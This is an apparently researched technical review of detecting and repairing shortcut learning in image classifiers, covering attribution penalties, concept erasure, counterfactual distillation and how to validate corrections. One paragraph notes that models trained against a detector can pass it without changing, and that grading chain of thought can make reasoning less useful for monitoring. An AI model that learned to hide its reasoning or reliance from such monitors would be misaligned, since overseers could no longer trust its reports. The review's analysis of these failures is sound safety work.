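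That second change is weak evidence because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a six-point change is only three images. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy from the watermark rose only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. Many of the increases that Li and colleagues count as amplified shortcuts on ImageNet are about this size. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence that correcting one shortcut can worsen accuracy when another is misleading.

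The Last Layer Ensemble method trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses fell to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The developer doesn't need to label the shortcuts in each picture but has to know which kinds exist.

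Correcting one shortcut can also help with another. For example, the Berlin group's penalty on skin markers also reduced the relevance of band-aids. How shortcuts interact may depend on their strength and on how the network represents them. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a model can rely less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is also present, but describes the interaction as an open question. On UrbanCars, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports slightly more complete corrections for backgrounds than for objects, which it attributes to the object's closer interaction with features of the car and the scene.

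### Two inputs with the same information

A penalty on attributions can succeed on its own terms while the model keeps the same rule. Suppose two inputs both reveal the hospital that took an X-ray: $x_1$, a metal token, and $x_2$, the brightness of the image's edge. Both are 1 for images from one hospital and 0 for images from the other. With $c$ as the evidence from the lungs, the model computes

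$$f = c + 2x_1.$$

A developer draws a mask around the token and penalises the squared gradient inside it, which is $2^2=4$. Fine-tuning could change the model to

$$f = c + 2x_2.$$

The penalty is now zero, but the output is unchanged for every image in the data, and the hospital still adds 2. Pasting a token into an image would not reveal the problem either, because $x_2$ would stay the same. This is a realistic concern for the chest X-rays described earlier, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

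Reliance can also stay hidden when there is only one spurious input, because a gradient describes only very small changes. Let the model be

$$f = c + 2(3x^2-2x^3),$$

where $x$ is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $12x(1-x)$, which is zero in both cases. Adding the token still raises the output by 2.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) object for a similar reason to methods that penalise local explanations. These methods work well only if developers make the model very smooth, which lowers its performance. Heo and colleagues instead train the model to keep its output stable when the irrelevant part of the input changes. This would address the second example if the changes were large enough, but not the first, where the mask misses one of the two inputs.

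### Tests of attribution penalties

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares how strongly networks trained in different ways respond to perturbations. The table gives the response to perturbing the spurious features, then the core features. The study introduces "Certified", a variant of the RRR penalty. Units differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

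| Dataset | Standard training | RRR | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with decoys | 497 / 332 | 4.4 / 7.7 | 0.9 / 39 |
| Skin images with decoys | 6,742 / 7,919 | 5,763 / 5,812 | 1.3 / 454 |
| Plants | 4,011 / 4,411 | 4,520 / 4,657 | 89 / 98 |
| ISIC skin images | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.90 / 1.07 |

RRR nearly eliminated the response to the decoys in the digit images, but reduced it by only about 15% in the skin images with decoys and increased it in the plant images. In ISIC, it reduced the response to the spurious features, but this was not a success because the network became almost equally insensitive to the core features. The certified variant made the network respond much more to core than to spurious features in the two decoy datasets, but in the plant images it reduced both responses by about the same factor.

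Earlier, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) also found little connection between attribution maps and performance on new data. Viviano and colleagues trained models with masks in which experts had marked the relevant region. This improved performance on test data that differed from the training data, but the improvement didn't correspond closely to how well the models' attributions matched the masks. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation doesn't always have a particular location in the image.

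The papers that developed these penalties describe them as a way to choose between models that fit the training data equally well. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) describes a procedure that trains a model and then penalises the next one for relying on the same inputs. The resulting classifiers can work in qualitatively different ways, which suggests that a penalty on gradients can change the rule a model learns and not just the explanation of it. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) reports that, in its experiments, explanations reliably indicated how well models generalised.

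Both sides may be right about different cases. A penalty has to change the model's rule if the mask covers everything that reveals the spurious feature and the gradient represents the model's behaviour well. If either condition fails, the penalty may leave the rule unchanged. Relevance scores can also suggest that the reliance remains even though predictions have improved. For example, A-ClArC improved predictions on images with inserted text, but the relevance of the text hardly changed.

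A test that changes the input can also miss redundant shortcuts. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight shortcuts and randomised one at a time. The prediction rarely changed, because the other seven outweighed the altered one. As a result, a test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured the change in the network's score found all eight.

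### When the network rebuilds the feature

Hidden reliance can also occur inside a network. The Berlin group's vision transformer still misclassified images with a timestamp after its measured sensitivity along the timestamp's concept direction had fallen to zero. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes one way this can happen: when training penalises one direction, the network can come to encode the spurious feature in directions at right angles to it. In a small artificial model, a linear probe could read the spurious feature perfectly after 100 training steps, while the original direction was still penalised.

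Recomputing the direction doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In the same artificial model, the spurious feature grew back between updates, along a direction that the output layer also used for the core feature. In some settings, removing the new direction lowered accuracy to about 50%, below the 65.2% available without the spurious feature, because it also removed part of the core feature.

*BiasFlow* (2026) reports using a penalty on gender information in a model that recognises blond hair. Across six comparisons, the accuracy of gender probes fell from over 90% to between 61% and 87%. The probes could therefore still detect gender to some extent, but these figures don't show whether the hair classifier still used it.

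### Why a probe removes the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe for a spurious feature tends to use any core feature that correlates with it, so removing the probe's direction damages that core feature. They prove that this can happen even when the probe could classify perfectly from the spurious feature alone.

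In a small example, the activations contain two numbers. The first is positive for women and negative for men, and the second is positive for nurses and negative for professors. A female nurse is at $(1,1)$, a female professor at $(3,-1)$, a male nurse at $(-3,1)$ and a male professor at $(-1,-1)$. A probe could identify gender perfectly from the first number alone, with the nearest points at a distance of 1 from its boundary. But a probe trained for the largest margin also uses profession, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy, because the direction $(1,1)$ puts the nearest points 1.41 from the boundary.

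The table shows how three corrections change the activations. The first removes the probe's direction. The second removes the difference between female and male nurses, which is a pattern direction computed within one class. The third is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) with known gender labels, assuming equal numbers of women and men, where 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are professors.

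| Person | Original | Probe direction removed | Pattern direction within nurses removed | LEACE with known labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| Female professor | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) | (1.8, −1.8) |
| Male nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) | (−1.8, 1.8) |
| Male professor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) |

After the first correction, female nurses and male professors have identical activations, so no classifier can tell them apart. A classifier that used only the second number, and therefore ignored gender, would now misclassify 90% of the people.

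Kumar and colleagues tested iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. They started with classifiers that had no reason to use the spurious feature, because it had the same value in every training example. A good removal method should leave such classifiers unchanged. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the spurious feature, the method eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the feature correlated with the label. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender and race as the spurious features, accuracy fell below 60%.

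Stopping the removal of a spurious feature early can increase a classifier's reliance on it. Kumar and colleagues used an artificial text task in which sentence length was the spurious feature. In one setting, at the point where the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the sentence length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

They found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains a network so that a probe for the spurious feature fails. If gender and profession agree in 80% of the examples, a probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy from profession alone, so that accuracy doesn't show whether the network has removed gender. On the tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce reliance on the spurious feature, and on MultiNLI it made a classifier that had not used the feature start relying on it.

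The proofs assume fixed activations and probes trained for the largest margin, but not all of the experiments depended on these assumptions. The results are strong evidence against these two methods. Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that other methods based on probes fail in the same way.

### Closed-form erasure and its limits

*LEACE* (2023) replaces repeated probing with a formula. It requires the edited activations to have no covariance with the spurious feature and finds the smallest change that achieves this. When the feature's label $Z$ is known for every example, the edited activations are

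$$X' = X-\Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z]),$$

where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between activations and label, and $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the label's covariance. For a yes-or-no feature, this moves the average activations of both groups to the overall average. In the example, the women's average is $(1.2,\,0.8)$ and the men's is $(-1.2,\,-0.8)$, so the formula subtracts the first from every woman and the second from every man. The usual version of LEACE learns the edit from labelled examples and then works without labels.

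LEACE avoids the gradual destruction that repeated projections can cause. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that, for a yes-or-no feature, LEACE rescales the activations and removes at most one direction. A linear classifier trained with an ordinary loss then predicts the feature no better than one that always gives the same answer. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the feature.

However, LEACE doesn't distinguish gender from a profession that correlates with it. In the table, nurses still have a positive second number and professors a negative one, but for female nurses and male professors, who make up most of the people, these numbers have shrunk from $\pm1$ to $\pm0.2$. A little noise could now cause errors for them. This also happens in trained networks. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a correction based on LEACE entangled the habitat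 with the bird on Waterbirds.

According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), a later method, SPLINCE, requires the edit to preserve the covariance with the task label as well as remove the covariance with the spurious feature. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also considers erasure within each class. In its example, female and male nurses differ only in gender, so comparing them does not involve profession.

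The pattern direction in the table works for the same reason. If it were computed over everyone, it would be $(1.2,\,0.8)$, about 34 degrees from the gender direction. So comparing examples within a class, as Delzer and Bender advise, matters more here than avoiding a probe. But another valid feature that correlates with gender among nurses would still distort the direction. Reactive correction would limit the damage to the examples it edits.

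Penalties during training can cause the same kind of loss. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show that regularisation can suppress core features along with spurious ones, but also identify conditions under which it removes only the shortcut.

### When the core feature was never learned

If a network gives the same activations to a waterbird on land and a landbird on land, the classifier will still treat the two birds alike after any retraining of the last layer or any edit to those activations, such as removing the background information. A correction that works on the activations can therefore succeed only if the network has learned the core feature.

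Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained networks' last layers on balanced data, as in DFR, to test how well the networks had learned core features. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% after standard training, but changed it only from 90.6% to 90.0% after Group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no group-based method beat standard training by more than one or two points once every network had a new last layer. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly improve how the last layer weights the features, not the features themselves.

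Much of this knowledge comes from pretraining. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not on the Waterbirds training pictures reached 88.2% with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the bird species, reached 94.0% without the Waterbirds training pictures and 94.3% with them. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns core features. Networks without pretraining did poorly on Waterbirds and on satellite images, but their disadvantage was much smaller on CelebA.

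One reason a network may neglect the core feature is that it learns the spurious one first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified network that this happens early in training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. With $\alpha=0.95$, the spurious feature has to be only about 11% stronger. The result concerns the order of learning and doesn't imply that the network never learns the core feature.

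In Alavi's experiment with a network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four shortcuts, retraining only the last layer on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%. Retraining the whole network on such pictures gave 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. The core feature was therefore learnable, but the original network had not represented it well enough for a new last layer to use. For a pretrained network on birds with two shortcuts, retraining only the last layer gave 95.7%, compared with 98.2% for the whole network. Pretraining isn't the only difference between these experiments, because the cats and dogs experiment also had more shortcuts and a harder core task.

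## How the repair should be checked and the next round decided

After each correction, a developer must decide whether to stop, correct the model again or look for another shortcut. The easiest way to decide is to run the same detector again, because it already measures the feature and often needs no new data. The loop of Pahde and colleagues and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) both rerun their own detection method after every round. But the correction may have trained the model to pass the detector's test, in which case only a separate measure can show whether the model still relies on the feature.

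### A penalty and a score with the same formula

The 2025 experiments with RR-ClArC illustrate the problem. The method penalises the square of the model's sensitivity along a concept direction $h$,

$$s(x)=\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))\cdot h.$$

Pahde and colleagues evaluate the corrected model with the TCAV score, which is the fraction of images containing the feature for which $s(x)$ is positive. They interpret a score of 0.5 as no reliance on the feature, so they report $|\text{TCAV}-0.5|$, which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

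The formulas for the penalty and the score both contain a direction $h$, but the paper does not specify whether it is the same vector in both. It recommends pattern directions for correcting a model and classifier-based directions for finding images, but doesn't say which kind the score uses. If the vectors are the same, training minimises the square of the quantity that determines the score. If they differ, they still represent the same feature in the same network, so the score is only partly independent of the training.

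For ResNet50, the table shows this score, the share of relevance on the feature, and accuracy when every test image contains the feature. Each cell gives the results for the black circle, the timestamp and, where available, brightness.

| Correction | Concept score | Relevance on feature | Accuracy with feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17, 0.30, 0.33 | 55%, 51% | 28%, 62%, 44% |
| RRR, exact masks | 0.19, 0.30 | 53%, 45% | 51%, 82% |
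| RR-ClArC | 0.00, 0.07, 0.00 | 42%, 34% | 76%, 96%, 79% |
| P-ClArC | 0.07, 0.11, 0.30 | 44%, 18% | 59%, 92%, 76% |

RR-ClArC clearly worked here, but the evidence is the accuracy, not the concept score. Even with a score of 0.00 for the circle, accuracy was ten points lower on images with the circle than on clean ones. The score also did not reflect improvements from other methods. RRR raised accuracy on images with the circle by 23 points while the score got slightly worse. On brightness, P-ClArC came within three points of RR-ClArC's accuracy, but its score was 0.30 against 0.00. One possible reason for the higher score is that P-ClArC leaves the later layers unchanged, so they would still respond to a movement along $h$ even though the projection now stops such movements from reaching them.

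A developer who ranked the vision transformer's corrections by concept sensitivity would have chosen the wrong one. Pahde and colleagues report the sensitivity itself for this network instead of counting signs. The table cells give results for the circle and the timestamp.

| Correction | Sensitivity | Relevance on feature | Accuracy with feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47, 0.45 | 16%, 21% | 27%, 42% |
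| RRR, exact masks | 0.24, 0.14 | 7%, 12% | 59%, 54% |
| RR-ClArC | 0.00, 0.00 | 14%, 21% | 31%, 42% |

RR-ClArC has the best sensitivity and almost the same accuracy as no correction. The relevance scores hardly moved, which would have been a warning to the developer. But accuracy with the feature inserted is a fairer way to compare RR-ClArC with RRR than relevance inside a mask, which is close to what RRR penalises.

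Counting only the signs of the sensitivities can also make the concept score misleading. If the sensitivity is $+10$ for half of the images and $-10$ for the other half, the score is a perfect 0, although the feature strongly affects every prediction. If it is $+0.001$ for every image, the score is 0.5, the worst possible value. Something similar may have happened with the electrocardiograms, where the score before correction was only 0.06, although the inserted noise led the model to diagnose a thickened heart muscle in 43% of the patients without one. RR-ClArC and P-ClArC greatly reduced these false diagnoses, but the score rose to 0.09 and 0.10. A developer who relied on the score would have accepted the faulty model and thought that both corrections made it worse.

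### Why a training target loses value as a test

A detector that is reliable for ordinary models may be unreliable for models trained to pass it. Suppose 50 of 100 corrected models still rely on a shortcut, and a detector catches 90% of these faulty models and never flags a sound one. The 50 sound models and five faulty ones pass, so a model that passes has a 91% chance of being sound. Now suppose developers train every model until it passes. If this training only hides the faulty models' reliance on the shortcut from the detector, all 100 pass, and a model that passes has only a 50% chance of being sound.

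This is the extreme case, because training against a detector often removes some of the reliance too. How much it removes depends on whether the model has an easier way to lower the score. The shortcut may also have effects that the detector doesn't measure, and the training doesn't penalize those. Before the correction, the measured and unmeasured effects usually rise and fall together, which is why the detector worked, but the penalty can reduce the measured effects without reducing the others.

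The same concern applies to language models. When the automated researchers of Chen and colleagues optimised for a single benchmark, they produced improvements that did not generalise. OpenAI says it aims not to grade a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, during reinforcement learning, because enough of this grading would probably make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Some of its training runs graded the chain of thought by accident.

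A penalised score is still worth recording, because a score that remains high after training shows that the correction has not achieved even its immediate aim. In VGG16, for example, RR-ClArC lowered the concept score for the black circle only from 0.34 to 0.22, and accuracy on images with the circle reached 64%, compared with 73% for RRR. A low score shows that the penalty took effect, but the developer needs another measure to learn whether this changed the predictions.

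### Inserting the feature into clean inputs

The most direct independent check is to add the feature to images without it and compare the model's output before and after. This requires a named feature but no group labels, and it tests the definition of reliance itself. If $x_i$ is a clean image, $x_i^{+}$ the same image with the feature and $p$ the predicted probability of the affected class, the average effect over $n$ images is

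$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p(x_i^{+})-p(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose adding a ruler to 200 images of benign lesions raises the predicted probability of melanoma by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.034, so the developer can conclude that the model still uses the ruler slightly. Counting only changed predictions could miss an effect this small, as it missed most of the redundant shortcuts in Alavi's experiment.

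The direction of the errors matters too. Pahde and colleagues' uncorrected ResNet50 classified 2% of non-melanoma skin lesions as melanoma on clean images and 85% when the images contained the black circle. This shift toward melanoma is much more specific than a drop in accuracy, which any disturbance of the image could cause.

An inserted object can change the output for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A band-aid may cover part of a lesion, and an artificial edge may disturb the network. As a control, a developer could paste a plain, skin-coloured patch of the same size into the same place. If the band-aid lowers the predicted probability of melanoma by 0.30 and the patch lowers it by 0.10, the band-aid itself accounts for about 0.20 of the drop. This comparison is a suggestion based on reasoning, and it assumes that the network has no separate reaction to the patch itself.

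The "clean" images also need checking. When Pahde and colleagues ranked supposedly clean images by their scores for the circle and the timestamp, some of the highest-scoring ones contained natural artefacts similar to the inserted ones. Adding a second timestamp to an image that already has one may have little effect, so the test would underestimate the model's reliance on the artefact. The developer can use the detector to find and remove such images before the test. The detector only selects the images, so using it doesn't make the test circular.

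Inserting the feature is also no longer an independent test if the correction trained the model on the same altered images. A model that has seen many timestamps in one typeface and one corner may learn to ignore only those. A safer test would use variants of the feature held back from training, such as other typefaces, sizes and positions. Generated images have the same problem, because a test that uses the same generator as training can't show how the model responds to changes that generator can't make.

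### Data from a new site

An insertion test covers only the inserted feature. Data from another hospital can also expose shortcuts that nobody has identified, as the Indiana X-rays did for the pneumonia model. The developer should run both the original and the corrected model on this data. The corrected model's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because patients at the new hospital may be easier or harder to diagnose.

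Even a fair comparison can't show what caused a difference. If the correction removed reliance on band-aids and accuracy at the new hospital didn't improve, the model may rely on something else that differs there. The new hospital's images may also have the same link between band-aids and benign lesions, so a model that uses band-aids still does well. The developer can check this by counting how often band-aids occur in each class at the new hospital. If the link is as strong there as in the training data, the hospital's images can't be used to test this correction.

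One new hospital is also only one example of how sites can differ. A thousand more images from the same scanner make the accuracy estimate for that hospital more precise, but they reveal little about accuracy at other hospitals. When labels are expensive, it is therefore probably better to label fewer images from each of several sites, provided there are enough images from the rare groups to measure accuracy on them.

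### A second detection method

The developer can check the corrected model with a different detector, without needing new patients. If the repair penalized a concept direction, the developer could cluster attribution maps, or hide the feature and measure how the predictions change. If the repair penalized gradients inside a mask, the developer could test a concept direction, which would be less directly connected to the training.

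The detectors should differ in what they measure. Recomputing the direction after RR-ClArC is a weak check if the developer uses the same layer and images, because the method freezes the earlier layers and those images therefore produce the same activations and direction as before. A more useful test would insert the feature into new images and compare the average change in activations with $h$, as Dreyer and colleagues did. If the two differ greatly, RR-ClArC penalized the wrong direction.

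A second detector can also be wrong. In the electrocardiograms, RRR modestly reduced false diagnoses, but the share of relevance assigned to the noise rose from 48% to 57%. That share can rise when the model relies less on everything else. When two detectors disagree, the developer should prefer the one that measures how changing the feature affects the output. A new detector is most useful for finding something to test, such as a cluster of images with rulers that was absent before.

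Bender and colleagues also compared counterfactuals from before and after the correction. In the Square images, the generator changed the prediction by altering the background before the correction and the small foreground square after it. The altered feature went from the copyright tag to the facial expression in the smiling task, from makeup to hair in the hair-colour task, and from follicle size to the granulosa cells in the follicle task. The makeup example shows how a model can use a more specific feature than the "male" label that defines the groups. But these are selected examples from the generator that also produced the training images, so they illustrate the change without measuring how often it occurred.

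### Feedback accuracy and other scores without group labels

A developer without group labels can't calculate worst-group accuracy, and ordinary validation accuracy may favour the model with the shortcut. Bender and colleagues propose *feedback accuracy* as a way to choose between rounds of CFKD:

$$\text{ACC}_{\text{feedback}}=\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

CFKD runs for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the model for which the teacher accepts the highest share of counterfactuals, generated from the validation images, as real changes of class.

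This score uses every validation image, whereas worst-group accuracy may depend on only a few of them. If the teacher accepts 180 of 200 counterfactuals, the 95% interval is about 85% to 94%. Small differences between rounds can still be due to chance. If the teacher accepts 150 of 200 after one round and 140 of 200 after the next, the intervals are 68% to 81% and 63% to 76%, so the drop is weak evidence that the earlier model is better.

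Feedback accuracy doesn't measure how often the model is right. A classifier may ignore the watermark completely but recognise only very broad smiles, and so label most gentle smiles "not smiling". Its counterfactuals would change the mouth, so the teacher could accept all of them despite these errors.

The score is also circular, because the validation images are new but the teacher and the generator are the same ones that produced the training data. Suppose an expert judges the stage of a follicle by its size, and the student does the same. The generator enlarges a primordial follicle, the student's prediction changes, and the expert agrees that the follicle is now growing. The expert accepts every counterfactual, so CFKD adds nothing to the training data and the student does not change. The repair still looks successful, because feedback accuracy is 100% from the start.

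A different judge would reduce this risk. One of the teachers that Bender and colleagues tested is a formula that compares the altered pixels with a mask $M$, which is $1$ where the core feature lies and $-1$ elsewhere. It accepts or rejects a counterfactual $\tilde x$ according to the sign of

$$\langle |x-\tilde x|,\,M\rangle.$$

If the core region accounts for 30 units of change and the rest of the image for 10, the difference is 20 and the change counts as genuine. This mask-based score served as an alternative teacher, but a developer could let an expert teach and use the masks to grade, or ask a second expert to grade a sample without seeing the first expert's answers. Masks would not help with follicle size, because enlarging a follicle also changes the pixels where its cells are.

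Worst-class accuracy, which ShortcutProbe uses, also needs no group labels, but it can hide a shortcut that affects both classes equally. In the earlier example with 1,000 bird pictures, a model that uses only the background gets 475 of 500 right in each class. Its worst-class accuracy is 95%, so a developer using this measure would prefer it to a model that ignores the background and gets 94% right in every group. ShortcutProbe's results on Waterbirds may depend partly on the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so a background shortcut does lower the accuracy of a class.

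If the developer can name the feature, accuracy on images with the feature inserted is probably the best basis for choosing between versions of a model. It uses all the clean images and doesn't depend on group labels or the penalised score. Pahde and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by performance on the validation set, but they didn't define the measure. The choice of measure matters because a validation set with the original correlation favours weak corrections, while the penalised score favours strong ones.

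### What eight images can establish

Even with perfect group labels, worst-group accuracy may be too imprecise to guide the next round. Suppose a corrected model classifies six of eight minority images correctly, an accuracy of 75%. The exact 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from roughly 35% to 97%. Below that range, the probability of six or more correct answers is less than 2.5%, and above it, the probability of six or fewer is less than 2.5%.

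| Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 35% to 97% |
| 60 of 80 | 75% | 64% to 84% |
| 600 of 800 | 75% | 72% to 78% |

Comparing two models on the same images helps, because only the images on which they differ matter. If the original model got three of the eight minority images right and the corrected one gets those three and three more, all three changes are improvements. But if the models were equally good, each change would be as likely to go either way, and the probability that all three go the same way would be $2\times(\tfrac12)^3=25\%$. It takes six changes, all in the same direction, to bring this below 5%, so with eight minority images the developer can detect only a very large improvement.

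The best of many rounds will tend to look better than it is, because repeated rounds make a lucky result more likely. Delzer and Bender had the same problem when they used two validation images per minority group to choose between many settings. The developer should keep one set of images for the final decision and not use it to choose between rounds.

This shortage doesn't affect insertion tests, because every clean image can be paired with a copy that has the artifact inserted. A developer may therefore know precisely how much a model's reliance on a band-aid has fallen without knowing whether its accuracy on real minority patients has risen. Finding out requires more unaltered images of those patients.

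### From the measurements to the next step

No study has tested a complete set of rules for deciding the next round, so the rules in the table are inferences from separate experiments. "Reliance" means the effect of inserting the feature, or another measure that the correction didn't use as a target. A change counts only if it is larger than its uncertainty.

| Reliance | Worst-group accuracy | Likely explanation | Next step |
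|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | The correction worked | Search once more and test at a new site, then stop if the results meet the limits |
| Lower | Unchanged | Another shortcut, or a core feature the model can't use well | Look for another shortcut, then collect data |
| Unchanged | Higher | The gain has another cause | Confirm the gain, then describe the feature again |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The correction missed the feature or was too weak | Check the penalised score |

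When neither measure has changed, the developer can use the penalised score to choose the next step. If the score is still high, the developer can strengthen the correction. If it is already low, strengthening the correction is unlikely to help, and the developer needs a better description of the feature, such as a direction from another layer or a mask. The vision transformer's sensitivity, for example, was already zero with penalty weights of only 10 to 50, compared with weights of at least a billion for ResNet50 on the same three features. A larger weight could not have reduced it further, but a mask did improve accuracy.

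Strengthening the correction also has limits. For VGG16 and the black circle, Pahde and colleagues tried weights up to 500 times larger than the one they chose using validation data. If a larger weight lowers accuracy on clean images before the model stops relying on the spurious feature, the developer should try a different kind of correction.

If the corrected model relies less on the shortcut but its worst-group accuracy hasn't improved, this suggests another shortcut, as with the cars that had both a misleading background and a misleading object. The developer should run the search again on the corrected model, concentrating on the images it still gets wrong. If the search finds nothing, retraining the last layer on balanced data, as Izmailov and colleagues did, can test whether the network has learned the core feature. If retraining doesn't help, the model probably needs more examples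 from the minority groups and more extensive training. The developer should also check that the output still responds to the core feature, because the correction may have removed valid information along with the shortcut.

Worst-group accuracy can rise while the model's reliance on the shortcut stays the same, for example because the correction also balanced the classes. Part of the benefit of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds seems to come from this balancing. The developer can keep such a model if the gain holds on new images but shouldn't record the shortcut as repaired. If worst-group accuracy falls, the developer should return to the previous version and try a weaker or more selective correction, regardless of the measured reliance.

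The loop also needs a definition of success. The algorithm of Pahde and colleagues repeats until the corrected model has "converged", but they don't specify a measure or threshold for this. Their three rounds on skin markers, band-aids and rulers don't provide a stopping rule either, because the researchers knew all three features in advance. A developer could set limits before the first round, such as an insertion effect of at most 0.02, worst-group accuracy of at least 80% and a loss of no more than two points on clean images. Requiring the whole confidence interval to meet each limit guards against stopping because of a lucky result. For worst-group accuracy, this may require more data. Eight correct answers out of eight give a lower confidence bound of only 63%, and even a model that makes no mistakes needs 17 images for that bound to reach 80%.

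Finding no shortcut is a good reason to stop only if the search would have found one that was there. To check this, the developer could plant a shortcut in a copy of the training data, train a second model on it and ask someone who doesn't know what was planted to run the search. If that person misses it, finding nothing in the real model is only weak evidence that it has no shortcuts. Even if they find a planted timestamp, they might miss something subtler, such as a slight difference between scanners.

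A developer can stop repairing a model without accepting it. If the model still relies on the spurious feature after different kinds of correction, or relies on it less only because the corrections destroyed valid features, another round on the same data will probably help little. The developer then has to train a new model on better data or restrict the existing one to settings where relying on the feature can't cause errors.
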